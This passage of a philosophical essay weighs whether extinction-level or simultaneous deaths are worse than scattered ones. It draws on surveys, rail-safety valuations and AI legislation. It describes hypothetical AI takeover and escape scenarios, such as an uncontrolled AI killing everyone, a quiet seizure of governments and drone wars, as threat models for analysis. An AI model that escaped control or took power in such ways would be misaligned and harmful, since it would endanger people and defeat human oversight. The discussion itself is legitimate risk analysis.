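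This explains well why the timing of deaths matters to a species, but it doesn't show that the dead themselves lose any more. In the model, a child's dinner fully makes up for the one her dead mother would have eaten. But a mother who knows she is dying may be glad that her daughter will eat and still want very much to live. The harm on the Last Day is that there are no more daughters, which is again the loss of the future.

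The model also leaves out disasters between a single death and extinction. If half of humanity died in a day, births could replace them within a few generations. Growiec and Prettner also assume that no family line dies out by chance, which is reasonable for a nation but not for Schelling's family of four. The family avoids bereavement by flying together but accepts a 25 percent chance that it will end.

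Growiec and Prettner infer a paradox from these results. People who come to believe that extinction is likely will care less about the future, and so will spend less on preventing extinction. They make an exception for people convinced that a particular measure would work. This exception may matter more than it sounds, because their model doesn't include decisions about prevention. Money spent on a measure that lowers *M* also raises the weight of everything that comes later, so someone who expects the measure to work has a reason to become more patient.

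### A 97 percent chance or 97 percent of people

In 2026 a dispute over a footnote in Bostrom's paper on superintelligence tested these ideas on the largest possible scale. In footnote 21 he allows the 97 percent threshold of his simplest model to stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. One reader thought this undermined much of the argument, and compared two deals:

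- The gamble: there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone gets 1,400 more years.
- The cull: 97 percent of people certainly die, and the remaining 3 percent get 1,400 more years.

The cull and the gamble have the same value in the model, 42 years per person. But the cull leaves 246 million people who can have children, whereas the gamble will probably leave nobody. The reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore think the gamble is worse. Nearly everyone would find the cull horrible, so they should also reject the gamble.

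The reader tried to remove other differences between the deals. A lottery could give everyone the same risk, and it could pick whole groups of relatives and friends to keep them together. That would spare the survivors much of their grief, but most of the dead would leave nobody who knew them well. A follower of Morgenthau would count that against the cull, though the survivors could still keep the libraries and some memory of what happened.

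Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that a launch at any risk below 97 percent would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk was acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the results were the same. People who care about ex post equality could object that a lottery, although it would equalise people's chances, would still leave some of them dead and others with 1,400 more years, through no choice or effort of their own.

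His point about killing is weaker than his point about equality. The cull could happen without anyone hunting people down, if the new technology had an unavoidable side effect that killed 97 percent of people at random. Launching it would still seem monstrous. The gamble also requires somebody to launch a technology that will probably kill people, so it is hard to see why only the cull should count as killing.

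The point about equality answers part of the argument. Under Fleurbaey's method with square roots, the gamble is worth 42 years per person, because everyone shares the same fate. The cull is worth only about 1.3 years, far below the 40 that people can expect without superintelligence. Someone who judges this way can consistently reject the cull and accept the gamble. A slight concern for future generations would not change her mind, because it would have to outweigh a large difference in equality.

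The reader conceded having overlooked unequal outcomes but still thought the argument failed. The same comparison applies to the later models, in which the best time to launch is often when the risk is still considerable. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of what remains each year, the best time to launch in the model without discounting is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. People would then have to compare a 32 percent chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 32 percent of humanity, or about 2.6 billion people.

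Catastrophe aversion hardly helps to choose between the original deals. With an exponent of 1.2, the gamble is only 0.6 percent worse than the cull, because the formula gives the last 3 percent of deaths about the same weight as any others. On Parfit's view, those last deaths matter far more than all the rest. The cull would leave three times as many survivors as his 99 percent war, and their descendants could go on for as long as ours would have. The gamble has only a 3 percent chance of leaving any descendants.

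## What people judge when they are asked

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about how much those last deaths matter, and he seems to have been right. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his comparison on 1,251 British adults in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). The basic version described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. (Parfit's figure was 99 percent, but the researchers used 80 to make recovery seem plausible.) Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, that between no deaths and 80 percent or that between 80 percent and everyone. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

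Only 23 percent did. Other groups answered the same question about zebras, or about a catastrophe that sterilises people instead of killing them. Another group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. The last group read that survivors would eventually rebuild and their descendants would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. Schubert and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran two versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause to work on.

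| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilises people | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Kills people, with a wonderful future for survivors' descendants | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

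These percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes differently, including a sixth of the British group and a third of the students who read the basic version. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in the ruins. The pattern remains if we include everyone, with the British share who found extinction uniquely bad at 19 percent in the basic version, 39 percent with the reminder and 67 percent with the wonderful future.

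### What the majority answer leaves open

The additive view predicts most people's answer to the basic version. The first 80 percent of deaths number about 6.6 billion and the last 20 percent about 1.6 billion, so the first loss is four times as great.

But the question misses people who give some extra weight to universal death. Suppose a follower of Morgenthau thinks that every death is 50 percent worse if nobody survives. If we score the death of 80 percent as 80, she scores the death of everyone as 150. Going from 80 percent to everyone adds only 70, less than the 80 for the first step, so the researchers would count her among those who don't find extinction uniquely bad. Her answer would change only if she thought every death was more than 60 percent worse. For a victim with 40 years left, that is like losing another 24 years. The experiment therefore shows that most people don't spontaneously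 give extinction an enormous extra weight, but they might still give it a considerable one.

Schubert and colleagues think people concentrate on the victims and forget the future. They asked about zebras because they expected participants to feel less for each victim, and more people did find extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras. However, people may apply a different standard to animals. Conservationists have long encouraged us to care about species, and someone who would hardly notice one zebra's death might be very sorry if zebras died out.

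The sterilisation version is closer to the Childless Ending, since nobody dies early. The British result suggests that many people care about the missing generations when the catastrophe kills nobody. The American increase was smaller and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.059). Even the British result has another explanation. People sterilised by a catastrophe that affects 80 percent of the population can still expect other people's children to outlive them, but they lose that too if everyone is sterilised. Participants may therefore have been thinking about what the living would lose, as Scheffler does.

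Participants who got the reminder read that humanity could recover if some people survived. Some who read the basic version may have assumed that recovery was impossible. For them, most of the future was already lost when 80 percent died, so they could agree with Parfit about values and still give the opposite answer. The description of a wonderful future ruled out this assumption, but it also changed how happy later people would be and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. We can't tell whether the happiness, the culture or both influenced participants' answers.

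People who did better on a short test of whether they question answers that seem obvious but are wrong were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view, though they want more evidence. But philosophers who have thought carefully about extinction still disagree, and people who are good at such puzzles may differ from others in many ways. The 86 percent figure for people focused on existential risk is even weaker evidence that Parfit is right, because many of them probably chose that cause after hearing his argument.

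### Extinction on its own

When people consider extinction without comparing it to a smaller catastrophe, the future seems to matter more to them. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In each of three samples, between 66 and 70 percent said that extinction within a century would be bad, fewer than 10 percent said it would be good, and the remaining fifth to a quarter said it would be neither. One version of the question explained that extinction meant no human would ever live again, but did not mention how anyone would die. Some people may therefore have been judging a future without humans rather than the process of dying out.

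Americans who rated a list of reasons gave high ratings to the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of the people who die. The first two reasons fit Knutzen's and Schell's views better than the additive view. Participants also thought extinction was worse if it was painful, but on average they considered it bad even without suffering.

However, people did not rank preventing extinction very high. In a sample of 251 Americans, it came sixth out of eight public priorities, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and preventing car crashes. The typical American in an earlier sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought the chance would have to be 30 percent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority.

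The researchers then tried to make the number of deaths more vivid. Half of a sample of 1,000 Americans first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. This lowered the median probability that people required for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. If people judged by expected deaths, it should have fallen much further. Extinction would kill 8,200 times as many people, so someone who would give the city top priority only if its destruction were certain should give extinction top priority at a probability of about 0.012 percent. The 9.5 percent median is nearly 800 times higher.

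Participants who had considered the city were also no more willing to put resources into preventing extinction rather than into schools or hospitals. Training people for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply probabilities by consequences didn't change their priorities either. Some people may believe that extinction is terrible but that governments can do more good elsewhere. In one sample, 92 percent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but they may not have expected the money to do much.

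Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in general and mentioned advanced AI only as one possible cause, so they could not tell whether people would judge extinction by AI differently. Surveys specifically about AI have asked other questions, such as how likely extinction is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, attendees gave an average probability of 50.5 percent to extinction or severe disempowerment by AI. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Neither survey question was about how bad extinction would be, and both combined it with an outcome in which people permanently lose control but may all go on living. For Morgenthau, these are very different outcomes, because people who have lost control can still mourn the dead.

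### Thirty deaths in one accident or in thirty

Studies of extinction can't show whether people mind simultaneous deaths as such, because extinction also prevents future generations. Studies of transport accidents come closer to showing this. In 1987 a fire at King's Cross station in London killed 31 people, and London Underground later paid for research on whether it should spend more to prevent a death in a large accident than in a small one. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the main survey, which Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes carried out in 1994 with 30 discussion groups.

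Participants were first asked whether they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. Of the 222 who answered, 67 percent disagreed and 20 percent agreed. They then chose between preventing small accidents and preventing large ones, where both options cost the same and would prevent the same number of deaths over 25 years. Forty-six percent preferred preventing small accidents, 23 percent preferred preventing large ones, and 31 percent thought the two equally good.

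The researchers also asked how many deaths the less popular programme would have to prevent, or how few the favoured one could prevent, for the two to be equally good. The answers imply, by the method the researchers now prefer, that preventing a death in a large accident is worth 0.79 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. Their original method gave 0.98. Some participants doubted that money could prevent large accidents, since each has its own unpredictable cause. This doubt could explain their choice of programme, but not why they rejected the statement about deaths, which did not mention money.

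Experts had expected the opposite. British Rail relied on their judgment in 1994 when it began to value a prevented death at £2 million, 2.8 times the ordinary figure, where many people were at risk or had little control. The number of deaths accounted for only part of the multiplier, which also allowed for dread and blame. The industry abandoned the distinction between the two values in 2003.

Recent disasters seem to make little difference to these judgments. In a 1998 survey of 130 people, 20 percent thought that the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. A train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London then killed 31 people. When researchers surveyed another 150 people, all from the London commuter area, 23 percent thought so.

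The largest surveys, in 2006, did find that people put slightly more value on preventing a death in a large accident. Covey, Robinson and colleagues questioned about 3,000 people, face to face and online, for *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (2010). According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, respondents valued preventing a passenger's death in a large collision 1.18 times as much as preventing a single passenger's death in a train accident. The victim's responsibility mattered far more. Respondents valued preventing the death of an adult who took a short cut across the tracks 0.41 times as much, and that of a drunk passenger who fell from the platform 0.33 times as much.

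In the formula for catastrophe aversion, if each large accident kills ten people, 0.79 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.9 and 1.18 to about 1.07. Both are close to neutral and far from the exponent of 2 that matches the traditional Dutch limit. In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) pointed out that many agencies give extra weight to large accidents on the public's behalf, without evidence that the public wants them to.

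These surveys are good evidence that most people don't think deaths are much worse merely because they happen together. That supports the additive view about the scattered Sudden Million and the Slow Million. But an accident that kills thirty people leaves nearly everyone's family, town and language intact. People could consistently deny that deaths in a train crash are worse than the same number of separate deaths and still think it terrible for a whole community to die.

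### Fear of disasters and indifference to numbers

People give large accidents little extra weight, even though they find them very frightening. Loomes, Robinson and colleagues write in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* that people are well known to fear death from some causes considerably more than from others. But greater fear doesn't always make people willing to pay more for safety. Jones-Lee and Spackman note that people dread a rail accident much more than a road accident, yet are willing to pay about the same to prevent a death in either. They suggest that the low chance of dying in a rail accident offsets the dread.

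People also care less about each victim as the number of victims rises. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues called this "psychophysical numbing", adapting a term that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used for the way survivors of Hiroshima shut off their feelings. In an experiment they published in 1997, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. The grant therefore came to about $1,100 per life in the first case and $100 in the second.

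This may partly reflect a preference for solving a large share of a problem, since 9,000 is 60 percent of the people at risk in the first case and 100,000 is about a third in the second. But people can be insensitive to numbers even when the problem stays the same. In a British survey of 1,103 people in 1982, more than a third of those willing to pay anything offered the same amount for a small reduction in their own risk of death as for a larger one.

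To see how fear and numbness can go together, suppose that a fatal accident causes units of concern equal to the square root of the number of deaths, and that a disaster causes 20 more. A plane crash that kills 100 people then causes 30 units, and one that kills 200 causes about 34. A car crash that kills one person isn't a disaster, so it causes only one unit. The first plane crash causes 30 times as much concern as the car crash, but each of its 100 victims gets less than a third of the concern that the person killed in the car gets. When researchers ask people to compare 100 deaths in one accident with 100 in separate ones, people can set these feelings aside and count the deaths.

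Numbness may also have affected answers to Parfit's comparison. If concern grows with the square root of the death toll, the first 80 percent of deaths cause more than eight times as much concern as the last 20 percent, rather than four times as much. Some people who seemed to hold the additive view may therefore have stopped feeling the difference between enormous numbers.

### Symbolic immortality

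Lifton also studied how people cope with knowing that they will die. He called one way "symbolic immortality", the sense of living on after death. *Meaning-Making Through Creativity During COVID-19* lists his five routes to it: having children, feeling part of a physical world that continues, religion, living each moment as fully as possible, and leaving behind work or people one has taught. Human extinction would close the routes through children and work. Someone could still find comfort in knowing that the atoms of her body will become part of a forest.

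Psychologists have tested a related idea, terror management theory. According to this theory, people reminded of death defend their culture more strongly, for example by judging its critics harshly, because they hope to live on through it. Defending the culture should offer less comfort if it is going to end too.

Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025), in *Apocalypse Now*, showed participants a video about the end of the world, a merely destructive video or a neutral one, and combined the videos with reminders of death. Thoughts of death came most readily to people who had watched the apocalyptic video and received a reminder, yet these people defended their worldview less. Their 2024 poster, *Thoughts of Human Extinction under Mortality Salience Reduce Worldview Defense*, appears to describe the same experiment and adds that the destructive video did not have this effect.

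This is roughly what Scheffler would expect, since people seem to care less about upholding a culture that has no future. But defending a worldview differs from having a sense of purpose. A person who becomes more tolerant of her country's critics after thinking about extinction might be as devoted to her garden or her patients as before. The method may also be unreliable, because *Not so terrifying after all?* reports a set of failed attempts to replicate the usual effects of reminding people of death.

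Thinking about their own death can also make people find less meaning in life. *Investigating the Role of Normative Support in Atheists’ Perceptions of Meaning* cites research in which atheists found less meaning in life than religious people did, especially after reminders of death. That fits Morgenthau's premise that belief in another life preserves the meaning of a death. It doesn't show whether people would find the end of humanity harder to bear than their own death.

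In the novel *The Children of Men*, the present generation will die and no future generations will follow. Hiller (2023) argues in *Valuing the "Afterlife"* that a reader who finds this catastrophic may not know which loss upsets her more, so the novel can't be used to settle that question. Hiller urges philosophers to work with social scientists, since we can find out how much we value future generations.

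A direct test would separate the two losses. Researchers could ask one group to imagine dying within a year while humanity continues, and another to imagine living to old age while humanity ends soon after their deaths. A third group could imagine both losses, and a fourth neither. All four would then say how worthwhile their work, friendships and hobbies seemed. If Scheffler is right, imagining the end of humanity should reduce people's confidence in the value of these things more than imagining an early death does. People might misjudge how they would feel, but researchers would at least have people's own predictions instead of philosophers' guesses about them.

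### What these judgments are evidence of

People's views about extinction depend partly on what they expect to happen if humanity survives. In a survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree about how bad extinction would be because one is more hopeful. On average, participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.

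People's answers also depend on how researchers word the question. Matthew Billet, a social psychologist, told DW that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilisation, the destruction of the Earth or even a change that leads to a utopia. Answers based on such different meanings can't be compared. Even when the researchers specified that everyone would die, between 23 and 77 percent of British participants found extinction uniquely bad, depending on what they had read about the future.

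If most people overlook the future until someone mentions it, their first answer is weak evidence against Parfit. But it would be a mistake to treat their answer after reading about a world without war or sadness as their real opinion. They may be right about that future and still be unsure whether an ordinary one, with its usual misery, matters as much.

Testing Morgenthau's view would require a different experiment, because none of these comparisons changes who is left to remember the dead while keeping humanity's future the same. Researchers could ask participants to compare the scattered earthquake with the valley earthquake, which also ends a community and its language, and tell them that in both cases the victims die at the same ages and the country recovers equally quickly. A second version could separate the loss of mourners from the loss of the language by letting the language survive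 among people in another valley who had never met the dead. If participants still thought the valley earthquake was worse, it would probably be because no one was left to miss the victims.

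## How much extra weight AI catastrophes should get

Nobody will know how much weight the public would give to the loss of mourners until someone runs that experiment. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing AI disasters still has to pick a weight, even if it picks zero. A rough illustration can show how much depends on that choice. Its figures are assumptions, except for the world's population and the average of 40 years that people now alive have left.

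### Four scenarios

On the AI Last Day, an AI system that people can no longer control kills all 8.2 billion of them within twenty-four hours and leaves no successors. In the Remembered Tenth, terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills 820 million people, a tenth of humanity, within a year. The victims come from every part of the world, so almost all leave people to mourn them. The population recovers. In the Scattered Tenth, the same number of people die over forty years in separate accidents involving AI, such as wrong prescriptions and faulty vehicles. In the Quiet Takeover, AI systems permanently take control of governments and the economy without killing anyone. People live as long as before, but their lives and those of everyone born later are a tenth less good.

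We assume each scenario has a 1 percent chance of happening, everyone who dies loses 40 years, and humanity would otherwise last a billion years at its present size. To account for catastrophe aversion, we can raise the death toll of each separate accident to the power 1.2. To account for the meaning of deaths, we assume that dying with nobody left to mourn or carry on is as bad for the victim as losing another four good years. The table leaves out harm to survivors.

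| Scenario | Expected fatalities | Years lost by people now alive | Years lost by later generations | Catastrophe-averse score | Years added for lost meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Last Day | 82 million | 3.3 billion | 82 quadrillion | 7.9 billion | 330 million |
| Remembered Tenth | 8.2 million | 330 million | 0 | 500 million | 0 |
| Scattered Tenth | 8.2 million | 330 million | 0 | 8.2 million | 0 |
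| Quiet Takeover | 0 | 330 million | 8.2 quadrillion | 0 | disputed |

Only catastrophe aversion distinguishes the Remembered Tenth from the Scattered Tenth. It makes their scores differ by a factor of about 61, but that difference depends on how we count accidents. Under Rheinberger and Treich's definition, which uses only the total death toll, a 1 percent chance that 820 million people die gets a score of 500 million, no matter how scattered the deaths are. That seems the better way to count if all the deaths depend on one flaw in a widely used AI model, because they would then be correlated, even though some victims would die forty years after others.

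The zeros in the last column depend on the assumption that what matters is having mourners and a society that continues. If the virus killed a tenth of humanity by wiping out whole countries, most of the dead would leave nobody who knew them, and the figure for the Remembered Tenth would rise by about 33 million years. Morgenthau's complaint about choice applies to the victims in all three lethal scenarios, since none of them chose to die.

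The Quiet Takeover is the hardest to score. It leaves mourners and libraries in place, so much of what Morgenthau feared losing would survive. But Jaspers, who thought life without freedom not worth having, might have judged it as bad as the AI Last Day. People might also find, as the Crow did in Lear's account, that the acts that once gave their lives and deaths a point no longer made sense. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". He was grouping together outcomes that may not be similarly bad. Someone who counts only deaths would find nothing bad in the Quiet Takeover, while someone who counts future lives would, on these assumptions, think it a tenth as bad as the death of everyone.

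### A premium of *m*

A 1 percent chance that 8.2 billion people die comes to 82 million expected fatalities. If losing meaning makes each death worse by a fraction *m*, the weighted total is

82 million × (1 + *m*)

The four lost years in the table correspond to an *m* of 0.1, which raises the total from 82 million to about 90 million. An *m* of 1 would double the original total to 164 million, but it would be justified only if dying unmourned were as bad as losing forty more years of life.

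Counting later generations makes a far larger difference. It multiplies the loss by 25 million if humanity would otherwise last another billion years, and still by about 250 if it would last only another 10,000. Someone who counts future lives can therefore ignore *m* when deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

People who do not count future lives can't dismiss the premium so easily, but for them it matters only in close decisions. Suppose a government can either remove the 1 percent risk or fund a health programme that will certainly save 85 million people, who also have 40 years left and would otherwise die separately. Without a premium, the government should choose the health programme. With an *m* of 0.1, it should remove the risk. If the programme would save 75 million or 95 million people instead, the premium doesn't change the choice. The premium also has little effect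 on Bostrom's conclusion about the living, since even an *m* of 1 would lower his highest acceptable risk only from 97 percent to about 94 percent.

Disagreement about the probability matters much more. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Irish Times cites a study in which 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38 percent. Hubinger's figure is about 26 times as high, for a much shorter period. For lost meaning to make as much difference, *m* would have to be about 25, which would mean each victim lost the equivalent of a thousand good years by dying unmourned.

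In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) argues that people who give such percentages are reporting how confident they feel, because nobody has past cases from which to calculate the chance of extinction as one could calculate the odds in a lottery. That is a reason to try several probabilities in the sum, but it does not make the probability less important than *m*.

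### Counting each loss once

The table's columns shouldn't be added together. The catastrophe-averse score isn't measured in years, and if its exponent was chosen because very large disasters could end civilisation, the score already includes some of the lost future, which the sum would count twice.

It is safer to start with the people who suffer each loss. We can count the years that victims lose, then the grief and hardship of survivors, and then, if we think they matter, the lives of later generations. Only what remains belongs in *m*. The variant of the Last Day in which machines raise children from stored embryos helps us check whether anything remains, because it restores humanity's future without giving the dead any mourners. If someone has counted the victims' lost years and still thinks they have lost something more in this case, she can ask how many additional years of life would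 be as bad to lose. If they seem to have lost nothing more, her *m* is zero.

Double counting is also a risk with the Quiet Takeover, which makes everyone's life a tenth less good. If that tenth already includes the loss of purpose people feel when machines decide everything, adding extra weight for lost purpose would count it twice.

### Killing and falling births

The table also leaves out an AI version of the Childless Ending, in which AI companions become so appealing that people everywhere stop having children. Nobody would die early, so expected fatalities would be zero, but later generations would lose as much as they do on the AI Last Day.

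Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set such endings aside. They define omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans. They classify it by whether states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself intended to kill, and call it unintentional if none did. If an attacker means to kill only some people but nearly everyone dies, they still call it intentional.

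In their story about states, countries program fleets of drones to strike back whenever an enemy crosses a line. Each counterattack crosses another line, and the war continues even as the people on both sides die out. In their story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal pathogen and tries to use the vaccine as a bargaining chip, but negotiations fail. The same number of people could die in both stories. Intent affects how much wrong the killers did, and perhaps what they took from their victims in Arendt's sense, but not how many years of life the victims lose.

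Critch and Tsimerman leave out infertility and falling births because killing is more abrupt and therefore arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologize in case this is a conceptual or moral failing. Urgency is a sensible reason to study killing first, but it doesn't show that being killed is a worse way for humanity to end than dying out through lack of births. The additive view and Parfit's view still differ sharply on how much worse it is. Critch and Tsimerman also include events that kill "almost all" humans, which groups Parfit's war that kills 99 percent of people with the war that kills everyone, though he thought the second very much worse.

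The line between sudden killing and slow decline is also blurry. In their scenario of an unintentional catastrophe, robots gradually take over work and politics. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most remaining humans starve within a few years. Many of the decisions leading to this could be ordinary business ones, and it would be hard to say on which day the catastrophe happened.

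### More than fifty people in a single incident

That could matter in law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses.

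The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user. An incident also qualifies if the model acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

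New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 or more people dead or seriously injured. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 adopted California's threshold and its reference to a single incident. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, uses almost the same wording as California's law.

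Neither law sets heavier duties for larger disasters above the threshold. A risk that 51 people will die and a risk that everyone will die both count as catastrophic, as does a risk of $1 billion in property damage, even if nobody gets hurt. It would be strange to let property damage qualify in place of deaths if lawmakers had been motivated by the idea that people lose something more when they die together.

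Practical reasons explain the single-incident rule better. An attack has a date and a place, so investigators can more easily show that a model contributed to it than to 51 deaths spread over ten years. Developers can test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but testing for thousands of small effects on public health is harder. Courts also have long experience with lawsuits over individual deaths.

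Politics also played a part. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of SB 53, which set the threshold at more than 100 people but covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and removed "scheme, or course of conduct". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), lists narrower definitions among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. This suggests a compromise about how much to regulate, though it doesn't show why legislators removed those particular words.

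The missing words could matter if an AI system escaped its developer's control and killed one patient in each of sixty hospitals over several months. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a lawyer could argue either that the escape was one incident with sixty victims or that each death was a separate incident. Under the earlier draft, the sixty deaths could have counted together as one course of conduct. The starvation in Critch and Tsimerman's story would probably fall outside the definition if AI contributed to it through thousands of lawful land deals.

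Both states partly make up for this by separately requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents". If a model escapes control and injures even one person, its developer has to report the incident, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Officials who received sixty such reports could notice the pattern. But the requirement does not cover a death from a wrong prescription if nobody had lost control of the model, so officials might never learn of most of the deaths in the Scattered Tenth.

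Congress had not passed a law of this kind by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have allowed the commerce secretary to suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that the act would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

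*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because it would also let a federal agency limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight.

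Limits on capabilities could prevent the Quiet Takeover as well as the AI Last Day. Under the state definitions, a takeover that injured nobody would count as catastrophic only if it caused enough property loss. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that addresses takeovers more directly, whether or not anyone dies. WLRN reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence, which they define partly as AI capable enough to dominate humans, including by overthrowing the government.

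### Living with a 10 percent risk

Hubinger gave his estimate in response to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The estimate set off a public argument about how to live with such a danger. In a later post, Hubinger said that current models pose a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. The L.A. Times wrote in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that anxiety about AI had reached new highs. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax.

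Many commentators compared this anxiety with the fear of nuclear war. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls President Kennedy telling the United Nations that everyone on earth lived under a nuclear sword of Damocles. Kennedy gave that speech in September 1961, the month Morgenthau's essay appeared. Kluth thinks the comparison fails once AI models become participants themselves, because they don't share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. Gunitsky makes a similar point about deterrence. Enemies can threaten a nuclear power's cities, but a rogue AI system has no territory or population to lose.

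These differences affect how likely a catastrophe is and how governments might prevent it, but not what the victims would lose. If nobody survives and nothing succeeds us, there would be no one to mourn the victims, whether AI or nuclear war killed them.

History is more useful for the claim that the threat is already taking away people's sense of purpose. The Irish Times asked, half joking, why anyone should invest in a pension if humanity may be gone by the next football World Cup. It had attributed the forecast to Coxon and brought its date forward to 2030, which almost triples the yearly risk. A 10 percent chance of extinction still leaves a 90 percent chance of needing the pension. Anyone who expects to die young, for instance from a fatal illness, has the same reason to stop saving. Scheffler's claim is different, because his cancer researcher would lose motivation even if she expected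 to reach old age.

If he is right, the harm could be considerable. Suppose again that knowing for certain that humanity will end would lower the value of everyone's remaining life by a fifth, and that a 10 percent chance lowers it by a tenth as much, or 2 percent. Each person would lose the equivalent of about ten months, and humanity about 6.6 billion years. That is a fifth of the 33 billion years that people now alive would lose on average from a 10 percent chance of the AI Last Day. People suffer this harm whether or not the catastrophe happens, so we should not multiply it by 10 percent again.

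But this assumes that everybody believes the forecast and never gets used to it. People seem to have got used to the threat of nuclear war. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* describes nuclear terror becoming a background feature of everyday reality. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, agrees that people dread nuclear war much less than they once did, but is less hopeful about AI. Eighteenth-century scientists who feared that the solar system was unstable studied it and found it more stable than they had feared. Schliesser thinks no discovery is likely to bring the same relief about AI, because self-improving systems may work in ways that people cannot follow in time to stop them.

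This doesn't show that the dread will last. Most people stopped thinking about nuclear weapons, even though thousands still exist and nobody discovered that they were harmless.

A gloomy public mood can also arise without any particular threat. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, uses "existential mood" for the shared feeling that arises from people's beliefs about how likely extinction is and how soon it might come. The title quotes a political scientist's remark from about 2017, years before the current alarm about AI. Torres also cites Bertrand Russell, who lamented in 1903 that everything humanity had achieved would perish with the solar system. Russell went on to write dozens of books and to campaign against nuclear weapons into his nineties.

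A threat can even give people a purpose. Coxon left his job over it, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. These examples don't show whether most people have lost or gained purpose, but they do suggest that dread is poor evidence for a large *m*, which concerns what the dead would lose. A government could reduce dread by keeping the danger secret, but the catastrophe would be just as bad.

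### What a premium would distort

The first objection to giving concentrated deaths any extra weight is that more people would die separately as a result. In the choice between the 1 percent risk and the health programme, with an *m* of 0.1, the government would save 82 million people on average instead of 85 million. On average, three million more people would die, each losing forty years of life, so that others are more likely to have mourners.

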